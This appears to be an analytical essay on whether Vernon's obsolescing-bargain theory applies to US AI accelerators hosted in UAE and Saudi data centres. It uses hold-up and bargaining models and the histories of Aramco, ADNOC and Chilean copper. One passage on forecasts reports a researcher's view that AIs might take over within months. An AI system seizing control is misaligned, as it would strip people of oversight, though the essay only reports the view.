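# The obsolescing bargain and leverage over AI chips hosted in the Gulf

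## The obsolescing bargain and the Gulf's AI data centres

The obsolescing bargain is the theory that foreign investors lose bargaining power to host governments once they have invested. The theory is that an investor can get good terms in the first deal because it can still take its money elsewhere, but the government has the advantage in later deals because the investor can no longer easily withdraw what it has spent. Raymond Vernon, an economist at Harvard, proposed the idea in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Scholars soon applied it to the expropriations of the 1970s, when many developing countries took over foreign-owned oil fields and mines.

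The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are building data centres full of accelerators, chips made for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs. Most of those chips come from US companies, and the US government decides whether they may ship. If Vernon's logic applies here, the Gulf governments should gain the stronger bargaining position as the data centres fill with equipment and US companies come to rely on it. The main reason for doubt is that accelerators age within years, and the Gulf states cannot replace them without US permission.

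### Vernon's argument

Eden (2000), in *The realist adjusts the sails*, traces the obsolescing bargain to a mismatch that runs through all of Vernon's work on multinationals. A multinational seeks profit worldwide and answers to its shareholders, while a state has economic, social and political aims, holds power only inside its borders and answers to its citizens. Vernon thought both were legitimate and that they would inevitably clash.

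*From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler) describes the stages of the clash in natural resources. At the start, the company can choose among several countries in which to drill or mine, and it has skills the government lacks, so the government offers it favourable terms. Mongolia did this in the 1990s, according to *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries* (Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal, 2015). The country's 1997 minerals law let the state promise investors that their terms would not change for a fixed period (such promises typically last 20 to 60 years), and an early agreement exempted the mining company Centerra Gold from income tax for ten years.

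Then the company builds. Nobody can ship a mine shaft home, and from this point the government can treat the investment as a hostage.

Success further weakens the investor's bargaining position. Generous terms seem fair before anyone has found ore, because the company is taking a risk that few others would, but they remain in place after a discovery has removed that risk. Diaz-Alejandro (1976), in *International Markets for Exhaustible Resources, Less Developed Countries, and Transnational Corporations*, noted that a discovery has often sharply changed the information available, and argued that this sets up cycles of bargaining strength between those who search for deposits and those who own them. The government also becomes dissatisfied with the deal when profits exceed what either side expected and flow abroad to the parent company.

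Meanwhile, people in the host country learn the trade. Diaz-Alejandro argued that local expertise makes a government's threat to run the mines itself credible. He thought this learning was slow, and even in 1976 he found it striking how few Chileans knew the intricacies of selling copper on the world market. Whiting's *Markets and Bargains*, a study of foreign investment in Mexico, likewise describes states taking control gradually as they climbed what the political scientist Theodore Moran called a "learning curve".

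Finally, the government asks for more. It may start with higher taxes or new conditions, and at the extreme it expropriates. Vernon, returning to the subject in 1998, summed up the host's attitude as "What have you done for me lately?" Mongolia introduced a windfall profits tax in 2006, nine years after its investor-friendly minerals law.

By then Vernon was thinking about more than mines. Eden reports that he worried about Asian governments with little experience of foreign investors opening large, capital-intensive utility projects to them, and that he expected the obsolescing bargain to recur there. A data centre resembles a power station in some relevant ways. It is expensive, fixed to its site and easy for a government to find.

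Eden and colleagues conclude that a bargain need not obsolesce if the company keeps bringing in new technology, products or access to export markets, because the host then stays dependent on it. This may be why manufacturers have kept their terms better than mining and oil companies. Earlier research had found strong evidence of obsolescing bargains in mining and oil, but Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, examined 563 subsidiaries of US manufacturing firms and found that their bargains did not generally obsolesce.

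### Sunk investment, hold-up and leverage

A baker is choosing among several empty shops, each at $2,000 a month. Her *outside option* is the best she can do if a deal ends or never happens. Here it is renting one of the other shops, so no landlord can charge her much more than the others do. She takes one and spends $100,000 on an oven, drains and a flue. If she left, she could sell the oven for $20,000. The other $80,000 is a *sunk investment*, which is money spent on something she cannot move or resell for near its cost.

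A month later the landlord asks for $3,000. The increase would cost her $60,000 over five years, but fitting out another shop would cost $80,000, even after she sold the old oven, so she pays. Economists call it *hold-up* when one side demands new terms after the other has made a sunk investment. The landlord has *leverage*, the ability to win better terms because the other side would lose more if the deal broke down. He might lose nothing, since the next baker would pay extra for a shop with drains and a flue.

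Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal model bargaining between a foreign company and a state. Before the company invests, neither side loses anything if talks fail, so two similar bargainers split the profits equally. Once it has invested, the company loses its investment to the state if talks fail. If the state then reopens the talks, the company gets a smaller share.

A baker who rents a shop can enforce the lease in court. Foreign investors also sign contracts, often under New York or London law, but Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal point out that those courts have little power to punish a sovereign state that breaks its word. States hold back mostly because they want to attract future investors, who will have seen how they treated earlier ones.

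Hold-up can begin the day after the company spends its money. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal also describe a slower process, closer to Vernon's point about local skills. As a country develops, it needs less from the foreign company, so a division of profits that suited the country at signing looks too generous to the company ten years later, even if nobody has behaved opportunistically and prices have not changed. This difference in speed matters a good deal when the equipment lasts only a few years.

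### The parties and the planned scale

The main Emirati company is G42, an Abu Dhabi AI group. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. Khazna, G42's data-centre company, builds and runs the sites. The Saudi counterpart is Humain, which the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund set up in May 2025 to build data centres and AI services. These companies work so closely with their governments that it makes sense to treat each government and the companies it controls as one party, the *host*.

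Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the accelerators at issue, but it cannot ship them to the Gulf without US government approval. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers export controls and issues *export licences*, each of which permits a company to ship a controlled item to a named recipient. The chipmakers and the US government together make up the *supplier*. Their interests sometimes differ, since Nvidia earns money from chip sales and BIS does not, but the host needs both.

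The *tenants* are US companies that rent or run computing capacity in Gulf data centres. They include ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle, and Microsoft, which also invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024.

The largest project is a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with a 1-gigawatt data centre. The US and UAE presidents unveiled the plans on 15 May 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the campus will cover ten square miles and be the largest outside the United States. G42 will build the campus and operate it with several US companies. The two governments reserved its computing capacity for US "hyperscalers", the few companies that run the biggest cloud services, and for other approved cloud providers. A week later, G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and other partners announced Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt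 cluster on the campus.

A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. The UAE's only nuclear plant, at Barakah, has four reactors that can produce about 5.6 gigawatts in total, so the finished campus could use nearly as much power as the whole plant. Saudi Arabia's initial plans were smaller. In May 2025 Nvidia and Humain announced plans for up to 500 megawatts over five years.

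### Oil fields and accelerators

An oil field can produce for decades, but the foreign company makes its main contribution early. Once the wells, pipelines and export terminal are in place, a government that has trained its own engineers can keep the oil flowing without the company, and it can buy pumps and drill bits from many countries.

The host controls an AI data centre's land, power supply and building, all of which last for decades. But the *installed base* (the accelerators already in place and running) loses value from the day it starts work, because older accelerators fail and newer models do more computation for each unit of electricity. To stay competitive, the host needs *resupply*, a continuing flow of new accelerators, spare parts, software and technical support.

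Suppose the baker's oven lasted four years and its only maker sold replacements only to approved bakers. A landlord who evicted her could run the bakery only until the oven wore out. He could still demand more rent, but each time he would have to consider how that might affect getting the next oven.

Whiting's evidence from Mexico shows how much the source of inputs can matter. In oil and the railways, where the Mexican state became sole owner, the technology was largely national and the share of local inputs was very high. In the assembly plants along the US border, only one or two per cent of inputs were local, and foreigners could own the whole business. There the government acted as a promoter and left control of production to the foreign firms. A Gulf data centre uses local land and energy, like the oil industry, but imported components, like the border plants, and it is not obvious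 which of the two it will resemble.

The political scientists Douglas Bennett and Kenneth Sharpe, whom Whiting quotes, concluded from Mexico's car industry that nationalisation is not a credible threat while an industry depends on outside technology. Whiting thought they overstated the importance of technology. Kellogg's and Del Monte also kept their place in Mexico, although food processing is not a high-technology industry, and he credited their trademarks and customer loyalty. His examples show that an investor can be safe without a technological lead, but not whether such a lead is enough to protect it, which is the claim that matters for AI accelerators.

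The host still has some leverage between deliveries. If it cut power or raised fees, a tenant that had moved important work to Abu Dhabi could immediately lose a great deal, whereas the host would feel a stop in resupply only gradually. What a host could take also depends on who owns the accelerators, which differs from deal to deal.

In Vernon's account the foreign investor sinks the money, but G42 is building the Abu Dhabi campus, so much of the capital tied up in the site belongs to the host. A campus designed for 5 gigawatts of computing has few other uses and would earn very little without accelerators. This exposes the host to hold-up by the supplier, which could wait until the halls and power lines are finished and then ask for new terms before licensing the chips to fill them. Because the builders are starting with 1 gigawatt of the planned 5, the supplier could do this more than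 once.

### Two bargains

Two negotiations go on at the same time. The host bargains with its tenants over rents, power, service and control of the site, while the Gulf governments bargain with the US government over how many accelerators may enter the region, who may use them, and what Washington gets in return.

Vernon saw something of this in 1981, when he asked, in a passage Eden quotes, how states proposed to deal with the fact that so many of their companies are "conduits through which other sovereigns exert their influence". In the oil industry, the investor's home government mostly stayed in the background. Diaz-Alejandro describes parent governments that left the business to their companies and stepped in when they judged it necessary. With accelerators, the US government is involved from the first shipment because they can't be shipped without its licence.

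The two bargains can shift in opposite directions, with the UAE gaining leverage over its US tenant while the US government gains leverage over the UAE. If G42's engineers become expert at running very large clusters, and OpenAI comes to depend on Abu Dhabi for customers across the region, the UAE gains leverage over OpenAI, much as Vernon would have expected. But the UAE would then also have more chips to replace and a bigger industry to lose, so it would concede more to get the next round of US licences.

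The reverse could also happen. A US administration that strongly wanted Gulf investment or diplomatic help might loosen its terms, while tenants with ample spare capacity at home could more easily leave a Gulf landlord. Gulf investment abroad is a further complication. Under the May 2025 announcement, G42 would lead a consortium to invest in AI infrastructure in several countries, including the United States, and whatever it builds there will be a sunk investment with the US government as host.

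## A bargaining model for an asset that ages quickly

The less an investment would earn elsewhere, the more the other side can take in a hold-up. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) illustrates this with a printing press. The owner rents it to a publisher for $5,500 a day, which just covers $1,500 in running costs and $4,000 for the press itself. A second publisher would pay only $3,500. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can cut its payment to just above $3,500 and the owner will still do better to accept, so the publisher can take nearly $2,000 a day. Without a second publisher, the owner could only move the press elsewhere, where it would earn $1,000 a day after running costs, and the first publisher could take nearly $3,000 a day.

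The press owner can hold up the publisher too. A newspaper can't skip a day and a lawsuit would take too long to help, so the owner can claim a breakdown and ask for more money. Klein and colleagues suggested that this was why newspapers generally owned their presses while book publishers, who can wait, generally did not.

They were most interested in common ownership as a remedy, but a company cannot merge with a state. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal considered the nearest equivalent, a new company owned jointly by the investor and the host, and concluded that it would not help because the host could still threaten to withdraw the right to operate unless it received a larger stake.

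### What a seized asset is worth

The worst a host can do to a foreign investor is seize everything the investor has built. Guzmán (1997), in *Explaining The Popularity of Bilateral Investment Treaties*, wrote that outright takings had become quite rare and that most conflicts between investors and host states fell short of them. But what the host would gain from a seizure matters even in a dispute over rent, because seizure is its fallback if the talks fail.

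Suppose a seized asset yields *v* in its first year and keeps a fraction *g* of its value each year. At an interest rate *r*, the second year's yield is worth *vg*/(1+*r*) today, the third year's is worth *v*(*g*/(1+*r*))², and so on. If the asset keeps running indefinitely, these add up to:

*v* / (1 − *g*/(1+*r*))

The values *v* = 100 and *r* = 5% and the ageing rates used here are illustrative. An oil field whose yield falls 3% a year and that runs for 30 years is worth about 1,190 to a host that seizes it. (The 30-year limit multiplies the formula by 1 − (*g*/(1+*r*))³⁰.) Chips that lose 15% a year are worth about 525, and chips that lose 35% a year are worth about 262. All three assets yield 100 in the first year, so the oil field is worth more than four times as much as the fast-ageing chips only because its yield falls more slowly.

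Even 262 is probably too high, because the formula assumes that the host can run the asset as well as the company did. A host that seized accelerators would have to run them without the maker's software updates and spare parts or the tenant's AI models. If the host had bought the chips itself, it would gain even less, because it could take back only the use it had promised to others.

If a cut-off stops resupply and the chips lose 35% of their value a year, the installed base is worth 65% of its starting value after one year, 42% after two and 27% after three. If they lose 15% a year, it is still worth 61% after three years. Even at the faster rate, the chips lose only about 3.5% in the first month, so a host could wait out a short cut-off with little loss.

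Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal model the talks with Nash bargaining, a standard rule in economics. In its simplest form, each side gets what it would have if the talks failed, plus half of whatever the deal adds. If a data-centre deal will be worth 1,000 from now on, after all costs, each side gets 500 before any chips arrive. Afterwards, the host could fall back on the chips. If they are worth 262, the host gets that plus half of the remaining 738, for a total of 631, and the foreign side's share drops from 500 to 369. If they are worth 525, the foreign side gets only about 237.

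In the extreme case, the asset is an oil field that the host can run alone. Seizing it would give the host everything the deal could produce, so the company has nothing left to bargain with. Fast ageing therefore makes the obsolescing bargain milder in this model, but the host still gains when the chips arrive.

### When the loss of resupply deters seizure

The comparison so far leaves out all the later chips the host would lose by breaking the deal. Klein and colleagues described how future business can enforce a promise that courts cannot, because a party will keep its word if the business it would lose by cheating is worth more, in today's money, than what it would gain.

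Thomas and Worrall built a model of foreign investment on this idea in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (working paper 1990, journal article 1994). Each year the company decides how much to invest. Once the output arrives, the host decides whether to take its agreed payment or keep everything. If it keeps everything, the company never invests there again. The host sticks to the deal only if this year's payment plus the discounted value of the payments it expects later is at least as much as it could take now.

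For a data centre, let *b* be the host's net gain each year from an intact deal. This includes rent, taxes and its own use of the computing, minus whatever it pays for chips and upkeep. If the deal would otherwise continue indefinitely, it is worth *b*(1+*r*)/*r* today, or 21 times *b* at 5% interest. Setting this against the value of the seized chips and simplifying gives the condition under which seizure does not pay:

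*b* > *vr* / (1 + *r* − *g*)

| Asset | Value if seized | Value left after three years without resupply | Yearly gain that deters seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips losing 35% a year | 262 | 27% | more than 12.5 |
| Chips losing 15% a year | 525 | 61% | more than 25 |
| An asset that never ages | 2,100 | 100% | more than 100 |

The last row, where the asset never ages, is close to Vernon's mine. The host would gain from seizing the asset unless it already received the entire yield every year, and no investor would agree to that. With fast-ageing chips, an eighth of the yield is enough to remove the gain from seizure.

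This also limits how hard the supplier can push, because the threat to end a deal works only if the host finds the deal worth keeping. If chip prices and US conditions left the host with less than 12.5 a year, it would gain by seizing the chips even if it never received another chip.

The host's outside option also matters. Thomas and Worrall assume that a host gets nothing more after it breaks the deal, though they note that having a less efficient technology of its own would make breaking it more tempting. If the host could buy or smuggle in other chips after a seizure and net 10 a year from them, it would need to gain more than 22.5 a year from the original deal, rather than 12.5, to keep to it.

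A bigger problem is that the host may not believe a cut-off would be permanent. The company would also lose from a cut-off, so both sides could gain from a new deal after a seizure. In a simple example by Thomas and Worrall, if a cut-off is final, the host will honour a deal with the efficient amount of investment as long as it values next year's income at least half as much as this year's. If the two sides can renegotiate, that threshold rises to about 71%.

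In the data-centre model, if a host expected to keep the seized chips and get its old deal back after a five-year cut-off, it would take a gain of about 58 a year to deter seizure. For a ten-year cut-off, the figure is about 32. A Gulf government might well expect the cut-off to be lifted, because Nvidia would lose sales throughout and American presidents change.

A threat can also stop deterring once it is carried out. In 1963 the United States suspended aid to Sri Lanka, which had nationalised the fuel-distribution facilities of several American oil companies the year before. According to Thomas and Worrall, Sri Lanka then nationalised almost all the remaining petroleum marketing facilities because it had already lost the aid. After similar experiences in Peru and Bolivia, the US government came to see such sanctions as likely to endanger American property as much as protect it.

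Suppliers of accelerators have one advantage that Thomas and Worrall did not consider. They wrote that a multinational could not generally expect concrete support from its home government or from other multinationals. But the US government can stop Nvidia and every other US chipmaker from selling to a host, so a host that broke a deal with one of them could not simply turn to another.

### Each delivery exposes both sides

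A mining company takes its biggest risk once. A company that supplies accelerators has to take the risk again with every shipment.

Without resupply, fast-ageing chips worth 262 on arrival would be worth only 72 three years later. A host that wanted to seize them would therefore do best to act right after a large delivery. If the supplier instead makes steady deliveries that replace the 35% of value the installed base loses each year, the host could seize chips worth about 262 in any year. Each shipment thus renews the host's dependence and gives it new American property that it could seize.

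Expanding from 1 gigawatt to 5 would multiply the value of the installed base by about five. The future gains that a seizure would destroy might grow in proportion, but they would come later and depend on more licences. If the host doubted it would get those licences, expansion would increase what it could gain from a seizure without increasing the future gains it expected to lose.

Thomas and Worrall found that an investor's best response is to start small. In one of their examples, good and bad years are equally likely, and the host values next year's income at seven-eighths of this year's. Investment then starts at about a quarter of the efficient level and reaches that level after three good years. The host receives nothing until the end of this build-up, because the prospect of a large payment keeps it from taking the output now.

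Some companies have behaved like this. Imperial Oil cancelled a tar-sands project at Cold Lake in Canada in 1981, after oil prices fell and the government introduced a new energy programme. When it resumed the project, it planned to invest in six stages. One executive said the company wanted "to make sure the incentives are still there". Thomas and Worrall also cite evidence that chemical companies staged their investments, even though this was less efficient, so that they would have something new to offer when host governments pressed them. Building the Abu Dhabi campus in stages gives the supplier the same opportunity, whether or not its builders intended this.

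However, the same model gives little support to the idea that continuing investment stops a bargain from obsolescing. In the model, the company invests new capital every year and the host never breaks the deal, yet the company's expected future returns fall over time and the host's rise. Thomas and Worrall concluded that the obsolescing bargain should apply to manufacturing too, unless some opposing force is especially strong. Kobrin found that the bargains of US manufacturing subsidiaries did not generally obsolesce, which suggests that such forces are common.

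Resupply might therefore prevent a seizure without preventing the terms from slowly shifting in the host's favour. It is uncertain how far this result applies to the Gulf. In the model, the two sides agree at the start on how the terms will change over time, and the company gives up a growing share because it earned so much early on. The US government has not committed to decades of export licences, and can ask for something new whenever a licence comes up for approval.

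### Empty halls and reverse hold-up

The supplier can also hold up the host, because the data halls the host pays for are worth little without chips. The same formula gives the amount at stake.

Suppose a hall with chips would earn its owner 100 in the first year and 3% less each year after that, over a life of 30 years. It would be worth about 1,190, the same as the oil field. A long life makes an oil field more valuable to a host, but it gives the host of a hall more to lose if the chips stop coming. A power plant is less exposed, because homes and factories can use its electricity, provided that the grid needs that much. If chips last four or five years, a 30-year hall needs six or seven sets of them, and the supplier can ask for new terms before each one.

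Klein and colleagues describe a small version of this arrangement. Tastee-Freez, an American soft ice cream chain, made its franchisees buy all the equipment for making the ice cream except one patented part, the feeder, which it rented to them for a dollar a month. The rest of the equipment was worth little without the feeder, so a franchisee that let quality slip and lost its franchise would also lose most of the money it had spent. This gave franchisees a strong reason to maintain quality, but the company could also impose that loss on franchisees that had done nothing wrong. Klein and colleagues asked what would stop the company from terminating all of them once the chain was complete. They thought the damage to its brand would partly restrain it, and they knew of no evidence that franchisors did this systematically.

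An accelerator is the equivalent of the feeder, and a similar restraint may apply. As long as the United States wants other countries to build on American chips, it has to consider what they would conclude if it pressured a Gulf partner.

A host may not need to avoid this position. Oliver Williamson, an economist who studied how companies make their promises believable, thought that making oneself vulnerable could be good business. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) distinguishes commitments, which support an exchange, from threats, which belong to a conflict. Both usually involve irreversible, specialised investments.

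*The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Williamson, 1985) describes a model in which a supplier must build special equipment before it knows whether the buyer will confirm the order. The supplier will charge less if the buyer puts up a "hostage", something the buyer forfeits by cancelling. A host that builds an expensive data hall for American chips similarly shows that it intends to keep the relationship going, and may get chips sooner or on better terms as a result.

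Whoever holds a hostage may invent an excuse to keep it. For this reason, Williamson says that a king who must send one of two daughters he loves equally is better advised to send the ugly one. An empty hall in Abu Dhabi is a similar hostage, because it costs the host a great deal but is of no use to the US government. A Gulf-owned data centre in the United States would be more tempting to keep, because Americans could use it. But the hall's lack of use to Washington does not protect the host from a US government that wants concessions rather than the hall itself.

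Williamson also favoured deals in which both sides own specialised assets that would lose value if the relationship ended. Each side keeps its own property, so neither has to trust the other with a hostage. American chips in a Gulf data hall resemble such a deal, except that the two sides are exposed at different times. Until the chips ship, Nvidia can sell them to someone else, while the owner of a finished hall can only wait. After they arrive, the host controls the building, the power and the roads to the site. Leverage therefore peaks for the supplier just before a delivery and for the host just after it.

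A promise to buy only American chips would reassure the supplier, but it would also take away the host's outside option. Klein and colleagues describe a similar trade-off at General Motors. In 1919 it agreed to buy substantially all of its closed car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years, so that Fisher would feel safe investing in the specialised machinery. That protected Fisher from hold-up but exposed General Motors to it. The contract included safeguards, such as a price limit of cost plus 17.6%, but after demand for closed cars rose sharply, General Motors came to think it was paying far too much. It solved the problem in 1926 by buying the rest of Fisher, a remedy that isn't available to a Gulf government dependent on US export licences.

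A host that fears a hold-up could build less, though. Klein and colleagues expected parties in that position to make fewer specialised investments and to pay for standby facilities they would not otherwise want. The host could put up each hall only once it had licences for the chips, and design its power plants to serve the public grid as well. This would reduce its risk but slow it down, which is a serious drawback if it is competing with other countries for tenants.

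### If the next two years matter most

The case for deterrence so far assumes a 5% interest rate, at which chips delivered in 2035 still have substantial value today. An impatient government would discount them far more heavily. The gain needed to deter it from seizing fast-ageing chips rises from 12.5 to about 59 at a rate of 50% a year, and to about 74 at 100%. If the host placed no value on anything after the second year, it would need about 83, and the supplier would have to hand over most of the yield to deter seizure.

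Cooperation collapses when both sides know which period will be the last. Thomas and Worrall point out that the host would certainly expropriate in that period, so the company would not invest. Klein and colleagues add that if everyone knows a promise will fail in the last year, trust cannot sustain it in the year before either, and so on back to the first year.

This unravelling happens only if both sides know when the end will come. If the end is uncertain, the effect is milder and works like a higher interest rate. With a 30% chance each year that later chips will turn out not to matter, a 5% rate effectively becomes 50%.

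Some serious forecasters now hold views that could lead a government to think this way. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the November forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario. All the group's forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Before the update, even the member who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

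They changed their minds after METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI was causing about 80% of the speed-up. A government that accepted these forecasts might decide that the computing it controlled in 2027 would determine its place in the world for a long time. It would then care much less about a threat to withhold chips in 2031.

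But the forecast does not by itself imply a short horizon, because very capable AI might make every later chip more valuable by letting it do more useful work. If computing became 4% more valuable every year and the host's gain grew at the same rate, a first-year gain of about 3 would deter it from seizing fast-ageing chips. The threat weakens only if the host expects a decisive period after which extra computing will matter much less. Rapid progress could produce such a period, for example if whoever led in 2027 could not be caught afterwards. However, Lifland and colleagues forecast when the technology will arrive, not who will win or whether later chips will stop mattering.

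Not everyone expects AI to move this fast. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a survey of reactions published a week later, reported that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence by 2030. It also had a section on the many sceptics. The bargaining depends on what officials in Abu Dhabi, Riyadh and Washington believe, and they may disagree with each other.

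If they all believed that the next two years were decisive, the host would gain leverage over its tenants. A company in the middle of the most important training run in its history would pay a great deal to keep the power on. The US government, expecting this, would have good reason to keep the newest chips at home.

The same urgency would hurt a host whose data halls were still empty. Like the newspaper, it would be unable to wait, and a licence that arrived six months late could take away a quarter of the time that mattered. Washington would then gain more by delaying the next shipment than by any threat about the chips of 2031.

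## What happened to foreign oil and copper companies

The obsolescing bargain became influential largely because of a few dramatic cases in oil and copper, mostly from the early 1970s, in which governments took control of investments that foreign companies could not move. But oil was also scarce at the time, exporting countries had begun to bargain together, and local workers had learned to do much of the work, so it takes some care to tell how much of the governments' leverage came from sunk investment.

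### Saudi Arabia buys Aramco

Saudi Arabia's first oil deal favoured the investor. According to *Saudi Arabian Oil Company*, a company history, King Ibn Saud did not want to give foreigners rights over the country's resources, but he needed money. He insisted on settling all the terms before Standard Oil of California appraised the ground, because he feared it would find nothing and leave without investing. The two sides signed the concession in May 1933. Three other American companies later joined the venture, which became the Arabian American Oil Company, or Aramco.

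Nearly forty years later, the Saudi government began to buy it. In late 1972, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Abu Dhabi and Qatar, all members of the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), reached a "participation" agreement with the oil companies on their territory. According to Resources' *International Oil*, published at the time, each government would start with 25% of the main concessions and raise its share in steps to 51% by 1983. The governments would pay book value, roughly what the companies had spent on their assets minus depreciation, plus something for inflation but nothing for the future production the companies were giving up.

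The host governments bought their stakes at a very good price. Saudi Arabia paid more than $500 million for a quarter of Aramco, according to TIME's *OIL*, which put the company's profit soon afterwards at more than 50 cents a barrel on 7.3 million barrels a day. At that rate, a quarter of the profits would cover $500 million in about a year and a half.

The companies continued to sell the oil. Aramco neither shipped nor marketed any, and its American owners did both. The agreement also required the companies to buy back as much oil from each government's share as that government wanted to sell, at a price that would probably still leave the companies a profit. Resources noted that the producing countries lacked the experience and facilities to market the oil themselves.

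The planned schedule did not last. In October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, Arab exporters stopped selling oil to countries that had supported Israel, and OPEC members raised prices after talks with the companies failed. MEED's *Saudi Aramco* puts the government's share at 60% in 1974. According to *Four decades that changed a company and a country* (Wald, 2018), the American companies gave up all control on 9 March 1980. The final purchase took financial effect from 1976, according to *1980s*, part of Saudi Aramco's own company history. The government had gone from no ownership to full ownership in less than eight years, while the agreement had given it about ten years to reach 51%.

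The former American owners went on providing technical services for a fee and buying much of the crude. The Saudi cabinet did not set up a state company to take formal charge of the industry until November 1988. The Los Angeles Times' *Saudis Will Form State Oil Firm to Reduce U.S. Role* described this step as part of a 15-year effort. Arab News, a Saudi newspaper, credits the gradual, negotiated purchase with keeping relations with the United States good, in contrast to the takeovers in Libya, Iraq and Iran.

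The oil market explains why the bargain moved so fast in 1972 better than sunk investment, which cannot explain the timing because Aramco's wells and pipelines had already been in place for decades. According to Aramco's official history, *Energy to the World* (McMurray, 2024), an executive who added up the owners' orders for crude in late 1969 thought he had made a mistake, because they were "right through the roof". The United States produced a record 9.6 million barrels a day in 1970 but consumed 14.7 million. President Nixon relaxed import controls, and his advisers decided that the need for oil outweighed their worries about the Middle East. Saudi Arabia's share of world oil exports rose from 13% in 1970 to 21% in 1973, and the companies' home government had little reason to confront a supplier it increasingly needed.

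Aramco had to expand to meet this demand, and its capital budget rose from about $40 million a year to about $5 billion. In Vernon's account, a need for new investment should have helped the companies. But by TIME's figures the government was collecting $7 a barrel in royalties and taxes, or nearly $19 billion a year, so it could pay for the expansion without the companies' money. The government still needed their engineers and customers, and it kept roughly those.

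The role of local skill is harder to judge. Saudis made up 82% of Aramco's workforce in 1971, but that doesn't mean the company was ready to run without foreigners. McMurray quotes a Saudi, later a senior vice president, who remembered the programme for Saudi professionals before the boom as limited. When the workforce doubled over the next five years, the Saudi share fell to 74%. A shortage of experienced Saudis may explain why the government bought the company in stages and kept the Americans on, but not why it could buy so cheaply.

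### Abu Dhabi keeps its foreign partners

Abu Dhabi joined the same 1972 agreement but stopped at a 60% stake. The Abu Dhabi National Oil Company (ADNOC) held 60% of the main onshore concession, known as ADCO. BP, Shell, Total and ExxonMobil held 9.5% each, and the Portuguese company Partex held 2% (Cahill 2021, *Everything at Once*).

*Awakening giant* (Victor, Hults and Thurber, 2012) attributes Abu Dhabi's reliance on foreign oil companies largely to timing. When other oil states were nationalising in the 1970s, Abu Dhabi was only beginning to organise a large industry and had little to nationalise. The UAE was founded only in December 1971. Few local people could run an oil field, and the risks were higher than in an established industry, so the emirate had little choice but to offer foreigners a large role.

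ADNOC then put senior managers from its Western partners to work alongside its own staff, and kept getting information and technology from those companies. Victor and colleagues rank it with Aramco among the best performers in the Persian Gulf, although Aramco had brought all its work in-house. Kuwait's state company, with reserves of similar size to Abu Dhabi's, struggled to maintain production. Evidently, a host could succeed without foreign shareholders, as Saudi Arabia did, but was more likely to fail than one that kept them.

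Cahill also describes ADNOC as "dependent on partners for technical leadership". Despite this dependence, the partners earned low profits after tax. They stayed because the fields were huge, the country was stable and they could count the oil among their reserves.

The oil companies' leverage was tested in January 2014, when their 75-year concession in Abu Dhabi expired. Total and BP accepted the new terms and took 10% each. ExxonMobil and Shell refused and left, but Abu Dhabi was able to replace them. Two Chinese companies, one Japanese and one South Korean took another 20% between them. Cahill points out that the shale boom in the United States had made it easier for oil companies to leave by giving them other places to invest.

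The need for technology therefore explains why Abu Dhabi wanted some foreign partners, but not why it wanted any particular one. Access to markets probably explains more of the recent choices, since Cahill writes that the emirate balanced its technical needs against a wish for closer links with oil-importing countries. Abu Dhabi also had little incentive to change an arrangement that worked, because it had very few citizens and a great deal of oil money.

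For AI chips, the number of possible suppliers matters at least as much as the host's need for technology. Abu Dhabi could lose Shell and ExxonMobil and still have Total and BP to help run the fields, whereas Washington can block exports from every US chipmaker at once. The UAE does have relevant experience, since its president, Mohammed bin Zayed, had taken control of Abu Dhabi's oil policy by 2016.

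### Kennecott and Anaconda in Chile

Theodore Moran's study of two American copper companies is the best-known account of how an investor might protect itself. In Eden and colleagues' summary, Kennecott built alliances in Chile and abroad and got nearly full compensation when Chile nationalised its mine in 1971, while Anaconda had no domestic alliances and got nothing. Kennecott did build these alliances, but later evidence makes the contrast in compensation look doubtful.

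*How Kennecott Succeeded in a Long-term Plan to Cut its Losses*, a 2011 blog article that seems to follow Moran's own text closely, gives the details of the plan. Robert Haldeman, who ran Kennecott's Chilean business, had thought since the mid-1950s that nationalisation was inevitable. The company had invested little in its mine, El Teniente, and did not want to risk more. In 1964 Eduardo Frei, soon to be president, called for the state to buy into the mines, and Kennecott surprised his negotiators by offering to sell 51%.

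Chile paid Kennecott $80 million for part of its ownership of a mine, and Kennecott lent the money to the new joint company to expand the mine. This replaced part of Kennecott's ownership with a debt that the Chilean state guaranteed and a US government agency insured. The joint company borrowed another $110 million from the US Export-Import Bank and raised $45 million by selling European and Japanese institutions the right to collect payment on future copper sales. Kennecott put in no new money of its own, yet it got a management contract for at least ten years and a cut in its tax rate from over 80% to 44%. Haldeman said the aim was that nobody could expropriate the company "without upsetting relations to customers, creditors, and governments on three continents".

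Anaconda had much more to lose, and in 1967 it refused to sell Chile any part of its main mines, as TIME's *Chile* (1969) reported. Two years later it gave in and sold 51% of them for $197 million in Chilean bonds.

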